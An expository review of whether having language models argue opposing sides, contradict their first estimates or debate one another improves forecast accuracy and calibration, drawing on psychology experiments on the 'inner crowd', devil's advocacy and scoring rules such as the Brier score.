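# Does deliberately adopting opposing perspectives improve an AI system's judgment and calibration?

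## The question, the methods and how answers are scored

Adopting an opposing perspective means taking up, on instruction, a viewpoint that conflicts with one's first answer or with a viewpoint assigned to someone else. Courts and committees have long relied on this practice, and psychologists have studied a version in which a person makes a second estimate that contradicts their first, then averages the two. Since about 2023, AI researchers have tried similar methods with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It is still unclear whether these methods produce more accurate answers and better-calibrated confidence than asking the same model the same question an equal number of times.

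In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asks models how probable it is, as of 14 November 2025, that the Doomsday Clock will stand at 60 seconds or less to midnight by the end of January 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses this symbolic clock to show how close it judges the world to be to catastrophe. The model must think briefly and finish with a number between 0 and 1. Suppose it answers 0.20. An experimenter who wants something better than that one number has at least five options.

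### Five ways to get a second answer

The simplest method is plain resampling. The experimenter sends the identical prompt in a fresh conversation, gets perhaps 0.10 and then 0.60, and combines the numbers. When the answer is a choice instead of a number, researchers usually call this self-consistency, which *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) describes as sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the majority answer. Requesting several answers in a single reply is different, because the model writes each later answer with the earlier ones in its context. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) also uses the label "Self-Consistency" for a prompt that requests three answers this way. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) requests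 five estimates in one call and describes them as interdependent.

Alternatively, the experimenter shows the model its own 0.20, tells it to assume that the number is wrong, and asks for reasons and a new number, called a dialectical estimate. The technique comes from psychology. Herzog and Hertwig, in *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* (2014), call it dialectical bootstrapping and its prompt "consider the opposite". They call the set of estimates that one mind can produce the inner crowd. Other psychologists use "the crowd within" to mean the accuracy gained by averaging such estimates. Averaging is the last step, and people easily overlook it when they apply the technique to language models. For instance, Schoenegger's group tested a self-critique prompt in which the model looks for errors in its reasoning and concludes with a corrected response, which replaces the first answer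 instead of being averaged with it.

A third option uses personas, which are characters or roles that a prompt tells a model to adopt. In the "simulated dialogue" prompt of Schoenegger and colleagues, Alex believes the answer is yes and Morgan argues for no. The model writes their exchange and then gives a probability based on it, all in one reply. On our question, Alex might cite wars and arms races, and Morgan might point out that the clock usually moves in small steps. In the other common arrangement, each persona gets a separate call and returns its own probability, and the experimenter takes the mean.

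A devil's advocate argues against a proposal regardless of what they believe. With a language model, one call produces a forecast and its reasoning, and a second call is prompted only to attack them. Then either the first instance revises its forecast, or a third call judges both texts and sets the final number. This method is similar to the dialectical estimate, which Herzog and Hertwig describe as playing one's own devil's advocate. But a devil's advocate in the strict sense gives only objections, so there is no second estimate to average with the first.

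The last method is multi-agent debate, which Du, Li and colleagues (2023) describe for copies of one model in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each copy first answers alone. A program then adds the other copies' responses to each copy's prompt and requests an updated response, and it can repeat this for any number of rounds. Du's group mostly ran three copies for two rounds. If the copies still differ at the end, a majority vote decides. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe the procedure as N agents, T rounds and a closing vote, so ordinary majority voting is a debate with T = 0.

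In that basic version, no copy has an assigned side. The copies disagree only because their output is partly random. Opposing perspectives in the strict sense appear only when a designer adds roles, for example by telling one copy to argue yes and another to argue no. The literature calls both versions "debate", but a result for one may not apply to the other.

The last step, combining the answers, deserves as much attention as the prompts, because the same answers can give different forecasts. For example, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.60 have a mean of 0.30 and a median of 0.20. A third average, which Douven also tests, converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), takes the mean and converts it back, which gives 0.26. A vote returns "no", because two of the three answers are below one half, and ignores how sure each answer was. A judge reads the reasoning and may settle on any number, including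 one outside the range of the three.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). The software turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoder draws one token with a pseudo-random number generator. A setting called temperature controls the draw, which *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. The usual formula divides each score by the temperature, exponentiates, and rescales so that the results sum to 1. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the decoder draws the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, it should draw that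 token every time. The model uses each drawn token to compute the next one, so an early difference ("unlikely" in one run, "possible" in another) can lead to a different argument and a different forecast.

In practice, even temperature 0 leaves some variation. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He and colleagues asked an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times for a short account of Richard Feynman at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses varied because the number of requests the server processes together changes the order in which it adds rounded numbers, which can change the sum. After the team made the order independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 responses were identical.

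Resampling changes only the randomness in how an answer is generated. The weights, training data and prompt stay the same. In one respect this makes a model a cleaner test subject than a person, because people remember their first answer, while a new conversation contains no trace of the last one. But independent draws can still share errors. If training has left the model with a mistaken belief about how the Doomsday Clock moves, every draw starts from that belief. It therefore matters whether a group is a same-model group (copies of one model) or a mixed-model group (models from different developers). *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) makes a similar distinction between prompting one model repeatedly and pooling answers from several.

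### Equal cost

All five methods use more computation than asking a single question, and extra computation tends to help on its own because averaging or voting over several answers reduces random error. When a debate beats a single answer, the arguing may therefore have added nothing. To rule this out, an experimenter has to compare each method with plain resampling that uses the same amount of computation. That means two samples for a dialectical pair and nine for a debate of three agents over three rounds. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) uses this nine-sample control, with the same model and the same spread of temperatures. Early work matched computation less carefully. Du's group compared debate with majority voting, but apparently used three votes against a debate that had generated at least six answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* notes that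 the debate studies it reviews did not equalise compute.

Comparing methods at an equal number of answers still favours debate, because debaters also use tokens to read each other's answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens per problem as copies of the same models that checked their own work in isolation. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) builds a theory on this point. Resampling leaves the whole token budget for reasoning, whereas debate uses part of it to read other agents' text, so debate does better only if what the agents learn from one another helps more than the reasoning it displaces. Researchers have not agreed on a single way to match budgets. The audits that *PACE* (2026) lists variously equalise thinking tokens, generated text or the shared context window. Providers also usually charge less for tokens read than for tokens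 written, so methods that use the same number of tokens can cost different amounts. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask forecasting studies to report at least the calls per prediction, the input and output tokens, the waiting time and the strongest cheap baseline.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, averaged over questions, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For example, a forecast of 0.20 that the Doomsday Clock will move to 60 seconds or less from midnight scores 0.64 if it does and 0.04 if it does not. Answering 0.50 to every question scores exactly 0.25, which is a useful baseline for reading results.

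Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The same forecast of 0.20 gives a log loss of 0.22 if the event does not occur and 1.61 if it does. The Brier penalty and log loss differ mostly for confident mistakes. Raising the probability on the wrong outcome from 80% to 99% increases the Brier penalty from 0.64 to 0.98, but increases log loss from 1.61 to 4.61. Log loss is infinite for a forecaster who was certain and wrong.

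Both are proper scores, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21. Saying 90% instead raises it to 0.25.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A model that gives 70% to each of ten events is calibrated at that level if seven of them happen, and overconfident by 20 points if only five do. Xu and colleagues point out that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate, and that about 30% of such events should not occur. They add that calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who always repeats the base rate can be calibrated but uninformative.

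Three invented forecasters show how the measures differ. Each answers 100 questions, of which 50 resolve yes. Forecaster A says 50% every time. B says 90% on fifty questions, of which 45 resolve yes, and 10% on the other fifty, of which 5 resolve yes. C splits the questions into the same two groups as B but says 99% and 1%.

| Forecaster | On the right side of 50% | Brier score | Log loss | Calibrated? |
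|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no better than a coin | 0.250 | 0.69 | yes |
| B | 90% | 0.090 | 0.33 | yes |
| C | 90% | 0.098 | 0.47 | no |

A is perfectly calibrated but useless. B and C are equally good at telling yes from no, and their Brier scores are nearly the same, although C claims near-certainty and is wrong one time in ten. A method could turn B into C, or C into B, without changing any answer on a multiple-choice test. In forecasting papers, "accuracy" often means a low Brier score, but in most debate experiments it means the share of correct answers, which doesn't measure calibration.

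### What averaging cancels

Two estimates bracket the truth when they fall on opposite sides of it. If the true value is 100, guesses of 90 and 120 miss by 10 and 20, but their average, 105, misses by only 5. Guesses of 110 and 120 also miss by 10 and 20, but their average misses by 15, which is no better than picking one at random. Herzog and Hertwig use the bracketing rate, the proportion of questions on which two estimates bracket the truth, to measure how much error averaging can cancel.

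Two forecasts on a yes-or-no question cannot bracket the outcome, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and all probabilities lie between. Averaging them still helps under the Brier score because the penalty is squared. If the event does not happen, forecasts of 0.20 and 0.60 receive penalties of 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20, while their mean of 0.40 receives a penalty of 0.16. Two forecasts can bracket the probability that the evidence warranted, but nobody can observe that probability on a single question.

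With more than two estimates, the useful quantity is error correlation, which is how much estimators tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. This differs from disagreement, because estimates can be far apart and still all be too high. Douven therefore distinguishes correlation between errors from the spread of the answers.

Suppose n estimates share a bias b (the amount by which all of them lean the same way on average), each has a random error with variance s² around that bias, and any two random errors have correlation r. The expected squared error of their average is then

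b² + s²[r + (1−r)/n]

The first term appears because averaging n estimates that each have bias b gives an estimate with bias b. The second is the variance of the mean of n correlated errors, which is the sum of n variances of s² and n(n−1) covariances of rs², divided by n² and simplified. For repeated draws from one model, r reflects the model's errors on particular questions, too high on some and too low on others, and b is the bias that remains across all questions.

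Let b be 5 percentage points and s be 10. A single estimate has an expected squared error of 25 + 100 = 125. Averaging ten estimates reduces this to 107 if r = 0.8 and to 53 if r = 0.2. At r = 0.8, even infinitely many estimates would only reduce it to 105, so after the first ten, lowering r helps far more than raising n.

Neither reduces the 25 that comes from shared bias, because averaging can't remove a bias that all the estimates share. Only adding estimates with a different bias can reduce it. Replacing five of the ten estimates with ones that lean 3 points the other way cuts the group's bias from 5 to 1 and its contribution from 25 to 1. At r = 0.2, the total drops from 53 to 29. An opposing lean that is too strong introduces error of its own. The formula treats all estimators as equally noisy and equally correlated, which real groups are not, but it shows where an instruction to disagree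 would have to reduce error to beat plain resampling.

### Four views

On the averaging view, a model told to doubt its first answer errs in a different direction, so the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth more often than two plain samples would, and their mean is closer to it. On the argument view, the answer improves mainly because the reasoning does, since arguing the other side turns up evidence and mistakes that a single line of reasoning misses. Defenders of the independence view reply that errors come from training and information, which copies of one model share whatever roles they play, so only sources that differ in those respects can lower r or offset b. On the advocacy-bias view, assigning a side adds a new source of error, because whoever has to argue for a conclusion starts to weigh the evidence in its favour, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, and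 ends up too sure of it.

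## The view that opposed estimates cancel each other's errors

On the averaging view, people have more relevant knowledge in memory than they use in any one answer. Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Think Twice and Then*, illustrate this with the number of hairs on a human head. Someone might estimate the density of the hair and the area it covers, multiply the two, and arrive at 100,000. If told to doubt that answer, they might decide that their density was too low and arrive at 150,000. On this view, when they can't tell which density is more accurate, the average of the two answers, 125,000, will probably be closer to the truth than the first answer.

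Averaging two answers cannot remove a bias they share, which is the reason to contradict oneself instead of just answering again. Herzog and Hertwig, in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), assume that someone who simply answers a second time draws on roughly the same knowledge, so only the random error changes. Someone who looks for reasons why they were wrong should draw on different knowledge, so their bias may also change, and perhaps even switch sign. The word "dialectical" alludes to Hegel, with the first estimate as thesis, the second as antithesis and the average as synthesis.

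### Asking the same person twice

Psychologists first found the simpler effect of averaging one person's repeated judgments. In the 1930s, as Herzog and Hertwig recount in their 2014 review, Stroop had people rank identical-looking weights by heaviness, some of them up to 50 times. Averaging more rankings from one person improved accuracy as much as averaging more rankings from different people. Because the weights looked alike, nobody could remember their earlier rankings, so one person's errors were as independent as those of different people. Later experiments have rarely come close to that independence, and in them averaging across people has improved accuracy more than averaging one person's estimates.

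Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people eight questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each, immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, registered their methods and analyses in advance and repeated the experiment with psychology students in Leuven. The table gives the mean squared errors from both experiments, in squared percentage points.

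| Experiment and delay | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, none | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, none | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In all four groups, the second guess was less accurate than the first, but the average of the two was more accurate than either. The improvement is small. Without a delay between guesses, averaging reduced the squared error of the first guess by about 8% in both experiments. In Vul and Pashler's data, that lowers a typical error from roughly 23.6 percentage points to 22.5.

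The benefit of waiting is less certain. Vul and Pashler found that a three-week delay doubled the gain over the first guess, from 47 to 95. Steegen's group in Leuven found gains of 48 without the delay and 50 with it, and a Bayesian test favoured "no difference" by about 13 to 1. They did find a larger gain after the delay when they compared the average with the second guess. But they hadn't planned that comparison, and the gain was larger because the delayed second guesses were so much worse than the first ones.

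Averaging also seems to help with some non-numerical judgments. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2026), people did the same face-matching task three times, and pooling each person's decisions improved accuracy.

### Telling people to assume they were wrong

Vul and Pashler asked for a different guess but did not tell people how to arrive at one. Herzog and Hertwig did, in their 2009 experiment. They had 101 students at the University of Basel date 40 historical events, ten from each century between the 16th and the 19th. None of the students knew that they would have to answer again. Fifty of them then saw their first estimates and followed four steps for each event:

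1. Assume that the first estimate is wrong.
2. Think of a few reasons why, including assumptions that may have been mistaken.
3. Work out what those reasons imply, and in particular whether the estimate was too high or too low.
4. Make a second estimate from this new perspective.

The other 51 students dated the events again with no special instruction and without seeing their first answers. As a benchmark, the experimenters also averaged each dialectical participant's first estimate with those of other people, one person at a time. They measured the gain on each event as the percentage by which averaging reduced the first estimate's error. Each participant's score was the median gain over the 40 events.

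| Averaged with the first estimate | Mean gain (percentage points) | Bracketing rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's repeated estimate | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| The same person's dialectical estimate | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another person's first estimate | 7.1 | 17.6% |

By this measure, contradicting oneself helped a little over half as much as getting a second opinion from someone else, and repeating oneself helped almost not at all. Accuracy rose for 36 of the 50 people who followed the four steps and fell for 12. Even with the instruction, both estimates fell on the same side of the truth for about six in seven events.

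The two groups also had different incentives. All participants could win an iPod, but their chances depended on the better of their two estimates in the dialectical group and on a randomly chosen one in the repetition group. The dialectical group's incentive was meant to encourage bold second answers. To check whether it explained the result, Herzog and Hertwig had another 50 people repeat their estimates under the same incentive. This group gained 0.7 points, so the incentive accounts for little of the difference.

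### How wrong the second estimate can be

The strongest part of the averaging view is a piece of arithmetic. Let the truth be T, the first estimate T + e (with e positive) and the second T + d. Their average misses the truth by (e + d)/2. Averaging therefore beats the first estimate when (e + d)/2 lies between −e and e, which simplifies to

−3e < d < e.

Herzog and Hertwig call this interval the gain range. If the truth is 100 and the first estimate is 110, then e is 10, and averaging in any second estimate between 70 and 110 reduces the error. A second estimate of 80 gives an average of 95, which halves the error. A second estimate of 70 gives 90, which is as wrong as the first estimate, and 60 gives 85, which is worse.

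For averaging to help, a second estimate on the same side of the truth as the first must be more accurate than the first, but one on the opposite side can be almost three times as wrong. This is why defenders of the view emphasize bracketing, where the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, and why they can recommend a second estimate that is worse than the first.

The range of second estimates that improve the average is also four times as wide as the first error, so it shrinks as first estimates improve. Someone who said 102 gains only from a second estimate between 94 and 102. If an instruction lowers every second estimate by 20, the person who said 110 now says 90, and their average is 100, the correct answer. The person who said 102 now says 82, and their average of 92 is off by 8 instead of 2. Neither of them knows beforehand whether the instruction will help.

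### A dispute over the same data

White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* (2013), reanalysed the Basel data and found no advantage for the four-step instruction. Their objection concerns identical second answers, which made up 20.2% of cases in the repetition group but only 0.7% in the dialectical group, whose members were told to give an alternative. An identical answer produces a gain of zero, and enough zeros among a person's 40 scores can make their median gain zero too. The median gain was zero for 29 of the 51 people in the repetition group and 2 of the 50 in the dialectical group.

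An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose someone's first estimates of five dates are off by 20, 60, 100, 140 and 180 years, and the averages of their first and second estimates are off by 25, 60, 80, 140 and 170. The reductions in error are −5, 0, 20, 0 and 10 years, with the zeros on dates where they gave the same estimate twice. The median reduction is 0, but the median error fell by 20 years, from 100 to 80.

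White and Antonakis preferred the second method, which showed the median error falling by 5.1 years in both groups, from 130.9 to 125.8 in the dialectical group and from 130.5 to 125.4 in the repetition group. It also fell by 5.1 years in the additional group that Herzog and Hertwig had run to check the incentive. White and Antonakis tried five measures in all. The dialectical instruction did better on the three that take the median of each event's change in error, but not on the two that compare a pair of median errors.

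Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, replied that people really are reluctant to change an answer, and that the instruction is meant to overcome this reluctance. They saw no reason to prefer a measure that ignores how often people repeat their first answer. They agreed that people can benefit from averaging their own answers without any dialectical instruction, and that the instruction's advantage in their experiment depends on the measure. They also said they had never limited dialectical bootstrapping to this one instruction.

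Both sides therefore accept that averaging one's own two answers helps, but they dispute whether contradiction adds any further benefit. Neither measure is clearly right for forecasting, because medians discard the large errors that count most in the Brier score.

The evidence for a difference in bracketing rates is stronger than the evidence for gains in accuracy. Two identical answers can't bracket the true value, but leaving out such pairs would raise the repetition group's rate only from 7.9% to about 10%, still below the other group's 13.6%. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, found a similar difference among 285 people who estimated properties of animals, such as lifespan and brain weight. They tested the four-step instruction and the display of the first answer separately, whereas the Basel experiment had combined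 them. The instruction raised the bracketing rate by six or seven percentage points whether or not people could see their first answers.

The instruction increased bracketing but did not make the average beat the first answer more often. With ties counted as half, the average won on about 52% of questions with the instruction and 53% without it. In 29% of bracketing pairs across the whole experiment, the second estimate was so far beyond the truth that the first was more accurate than the average. By the original Basel measure, 44% of people who contradicted themselves gained from averaging and 34% lost, compared with 15% and 4% of those who just answered again. Whether contradiction produced the larger mean gain depended on whether the analysis trimmed the most extreme fifth of participants at each end, as Herzog and Hertwig had done in 2009.

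Other experiments have had mixed results. In their 2014 review, Herzog and Hertwig report that contradiction again produced larger gains than repetition in their follow-up study with percentage questions. Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda (2023) used similar questions in *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd*. In their first experiment, with about 150 people per group, contradiction reduced mean squared error by roughly 44 and repetition by roughly 16 (taking the midpoints of the confidence intervals). In the second, with about 30 students per group, contradiction reduced it by roughly 23 and repetition by roughly 42. Contradicting an answer also took more than twice as long as repeating it, so the repeaters could have made at least one more guess in the same time.

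### One person's guesses against two people's

*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) has unusually good data on how large a crowd one person can imitate by guessing repeatedly. At the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain invited visitors to guess how many small objects filled a large plastic champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000. The competitions drew about 1.2 million guesses, and each year some 60,000 people guessed more than once. The researchers divided each guess by the true number and took the logarithm, so that guessing double and guessing half count as equally large errors.

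Averaging a person's first two guesses beat either guess alone in all three years. But averaging ten guesses from one person was only as good as averaging the guesses of 1.6 to 2.0 people. The extrapolated figure for an unlimited number of guesses was 1.6 to 2.1 people. Part of this benefit came from learning, because later guesses tended to be better. Averaging each person's guesses in random order removed this effect and lowered the equivalent to about 1.5 people.

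The ceiling follows from splitting each error into three parts: a bias μ that the whole population shares, a personal bias with variance τ² across people, and random noise with variance σ² from one guess to the next. Unlimited guesses from one person remove the noise and leave an expected squared error of μ² + τ². Averaging one guess from each of T people leaves μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T. The two are equal when

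T = 1 + σ²/τ².

In the casino data, personal bias varied about twice as much as noise, so T, the number of people whose averaged guesses would be as accurate as the average of unlimited guesses from one person, is about 1.5. Averaging doesn't reduce μ, the bias everyone shares, whether the guesses come from one person or many. In 2015, the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was still 86% too high.

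Waiting helped here. Two guesses that a player entered at the same moment had a correlation above 0.8 and landed on opposite sides of the truth about 15% of the time. When the guesses were several weeks apart, the correlation dropped to about 0.5 and they landed on opposite sides more than 25% of the time. This evidence for delay draws on more data than the Leuven experiment, but players chose when to guess again, and those who waited may have differed in other ways. Even with unlimited delays, averaging one player's guesses was estimated to help at most as much as averaging the guesses of just under two people.

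The casino participants were not told to contradict themselves, so these results show the limits of repetition and delay. Defenders of the averaging view can reply that contradiction is meant to change a person's bias, which repetition does not change. The Basel figures suggest that contradiction changes this bias only in part, since another person's estimate still brought a larger gain than a dialectical one.

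### The argument for language models

AI researchers have already borrowed from this literature. *Probing LLM World Models* (2025) applies "wisdom of crowds" decoding to models' rough numerical estimates and cites Vul and Pashler. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites the human experiments without assuming that the same mechanism operates in a model. Applying the dialectical method to models depends on several assumptions, some much more plausible than others.

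One assumption behind this view is that a model has more relevant knowledge than it uses in a single answer. This is plausible, because a short forecast about the Doomsday Clock can mention only a few considerations, and a model that wrote about wars in one run may write about the clock's history of small movements in another.

The view also depends on the model using some of that unused knowledge when it is told to assume its first answer is wrong. The model could instead change its estimate from 0.20 to 0.35 because the prompt calls for a different number, and then write reasons to fit. This is unsettled even for people, because the Basel analysis compared their estimates and not the reasons behind them.

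Averaging is easier for a program than for a person, because a program can weight two estimates equally every time. Herzog and Hertwig report that people often choose one of their two estimates or weight them unequally, and that they would do better by always taking the plain average.

The second forecast must also fall in the gain range. For probabilities, this range contains the probability the evidence warrants, because the expected Brier score rises with the squared distance from that probability. If the evidence warrants 0.30 and the model first says 0.36, averaging in a second forecast helps in expectation if that forecast is between 0.12 and 0.36. Most of the human evidence concerns quantities such as dates and percentages of land or people, not probabilities of events. In 2014, Herzog and Hertwig knew of only one study of confidence judgments, and it found no benefit from averaging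 the same person's judgments.

The hardest premise to defend is that contradiction works better than plain resampling. When people remember their first answer, it pulls their second towards it. Resampling a model avoids this, as the identical weights did for Stroop's participants. Herzog and Hertwig advise using other people's estimates where possible, otherwise hiding one's earlier estimate or waiting, and playing devil's advocate only when neither is feasible. An earlier estimate can always be hidden from a model, but a dialectical prompt has to show it.

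Suppose that a model's forecasts on a given question lean u points too high on average, with variance s². The average of two plain samples then has an expected squared error of u² + s²/2. If one sample is replaced with a dialectical estimate that has the same variance, an independent random error and a lean of w, the expected squared error becomes ((u + w)/2)² + s²/2. This is smaller when w lies between −3u and u, which is the gain range again, with leans in place of errors. If u and s are both 10 points, the expected squared error for two plain samples is 150. A dialectical estimate that leans 4 points too high reduces it to 99, and one that leans 35 points too low raises it to 206. If the model has no lean on the question, any lean that the instruction introduces makes the average worse.

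More capable models may benefit more or less from opposed estimates. Fiechter and Kornell (2021) studied the effect of skill on people's guesses in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, where participants estimated how many asterisks had appeared on a screen. Averaging one person's repeated guesses helped untrained participants. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, first guesses had about a fifth as much squared error, and averaging a person's own guesses no longer helped because they varied too little, though averaging different people's guesses still did. If a capable model behaves like a trained guesser, plain resampling has little random error to cancel, and most of the remaining error is the bias that an instruction to contradict the first answer is supposed to change. But when that bias is small, the instruction improves the average only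 if it shifts the answer in the right direction and by a small amount.

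## The view that arguing the other side exposes mistakes

Averaging works whether or not the second estimate comes with good reasons, but on the argument view, the improvement comes from the reasons. Suppose a model gives 0.20 on the Doomsday Clock question because it wrongly assumes that the clock often moves by half a minute at a time. Averaging 0.20 with another forecast only reduces the mistake's effect. An opponent who asks how often the clock has moved that far can remove the mistake completely, leaving no reason to keep the 0.20, even as half of an average. Defenders of this view expect an opponent to help most when the first line of reasoning stopped too early.

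John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who cannot answer the objections to their opinion have no good grounds for preferring it. He wanted them to hear those objections from people who believe them. If a true opinion had no opponents, he wanted its holders to imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. Psychologists have since compared sincere opponents with people assigned to argue the other side, and designers of AI debates mostly rely on assigned opponents.

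*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) draws on the argument in Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's *The Enigma of Reason* that human reasoning evolved mainly as a social process. In Mercier and Sperber's account, people reason to justify themselves to others and to check what others tell them. Someone making a case can stop at the first passable reason, because a listener will object if it is too weak. The listener examines the argument more strictly to avoid believing something false. People therefore criticise other people's arguments better than their own. If this is right, someone reasoning alone will collect reasons for one side and check few of them, while two people who disagree can each argue one side and check the other's reasons. The account also suggests that telling people to doubt themselves should help less than giving them someone to argue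 with.

### Considering the opposite

People who argue only with themselves can become less biased with the right instruction. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They credit Francis Bacon with noticing this first.

In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies of whether it deters murder, one suggesting that it does and one suggesting that it doesn't. Readers in this situation usually find the study that agrees with them more convincing and end up surer of their original opinion. The experimenters asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which made little difference. They asked others to check, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had favoured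 the other side. These participants rated the two studies more evenly, and their opinions did not move further apart.

The other experiment was about the questions people choose to find out whether someone has a certain personality trait, such as being outgoing. People tend to pick questions that invite confirming answers. Materials that drew attention to the opposite trait reduced this tendency more than asking people to be unbiased did.

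A likely explanation is that people asked to be fair believe they already are, so they see nothing to correct. Considering the opposite gives them a specific check. A reader who dismissed a study for its small sample has to ask whether they would have objected to the sample if the study had agreed with them. However, both experiments measured bias, not accuracy. A reader who is equally strict with studies on each side can still be wrong about whether the death penalty deters murder.

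In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested the technique on anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their own numerical estimate towards it. They proposed that people who see the number think of knowledge that fits it, so listing reasons why it is inappropriate should make them think of other knowledge. When experts in a real-world setting listed arguments against the suggested value, it had less influence on their estimates. This is some evidence that the reasons themselves matter, which the Basel dating experiment could not show because it compared only the estimates. The result does not show whether listing reasons also reduces overconfidence.

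### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared three ways for a group to make a strategic business decision. Some groups worked towards consensus. Others had some members play devil's advocate. The rest used dialectical inquiry, in which part of the group builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the two sides then debate. Groups that used either form of structured conflict made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than the consensus groups did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the decision.

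Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of such experiments similarly found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not, as summarised by De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise report that both techniques improve group performance over approaches that rely on an expert and involve no conflict. This comparison has a weakness that matters for AI. People who read an expert's recommendation and a critique of it have more material than people who read only the recommendation. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra material, in which case a second expert's report would also provide that part of the benefit.

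Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, gave groups a problem in which each member held a clue that nobody else had, and the group needed all the clues to find the best answer. Teams often fail at such problems because members don't share or properly weigh what only they know. In half of the conditions, the researchers told one member to act as devil's advocate by questioning assumptions, probing lines of thinking and encouraging the others to think differently. Roberto (2012) reports that these groups performed much better than groups with the standard instructions. He adds that the researchers did not observe what the devil's advocates did, so it is unclear whether they found errors or just got people to mention their clues. Getting members to mention their clues would not help copies of a model that all received the same prompt, because none of them has a clue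 that the others lack.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, doubts that assigning someone to disagree can reproduce the effects of real disagreement. An excerpt from her book, published by Spirituality & Health as *how to make the best decisions* (2018), describes an experiment on how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant favoured a low award and saw arguments that the experimenters had written in advance but presented as coming from other participants. Two of these supposed participants agreed with the real one. In the conditions with dissent, a third argued for a high award. Some participants believed that the dissenter was sincere, and others believed that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

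Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that the devil's advocate in this earlier comparison mainly prompted people to think of more support for their initial view. Their new experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, and compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate privately disagreed with it, or did not know the advocate's private view. Sincere dissent was superior to all three, even when the advocate believed the assigned position, apparently because the advocate was still speaking on instruction. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people who truly believe something different stimulate our thinking,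 but that we can't argue properly with someone who is pretending.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a similar result for 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three. In some groups all three members initially favoured the same option, and in others they were split. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option.

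These findings are consistent with the earlier ones because the comparisons differ. Schwenk's review compared assigned dissent with no dissent, while Nemeth's main comparison was between assigned and sincere dissent. An assigned opponent can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one, and a group whose members all agree has no sincere dissenter. Nemeth's team also didn't measure accuracy, and people can propose more and better solutions without becoming better at judging which of two answers is right.

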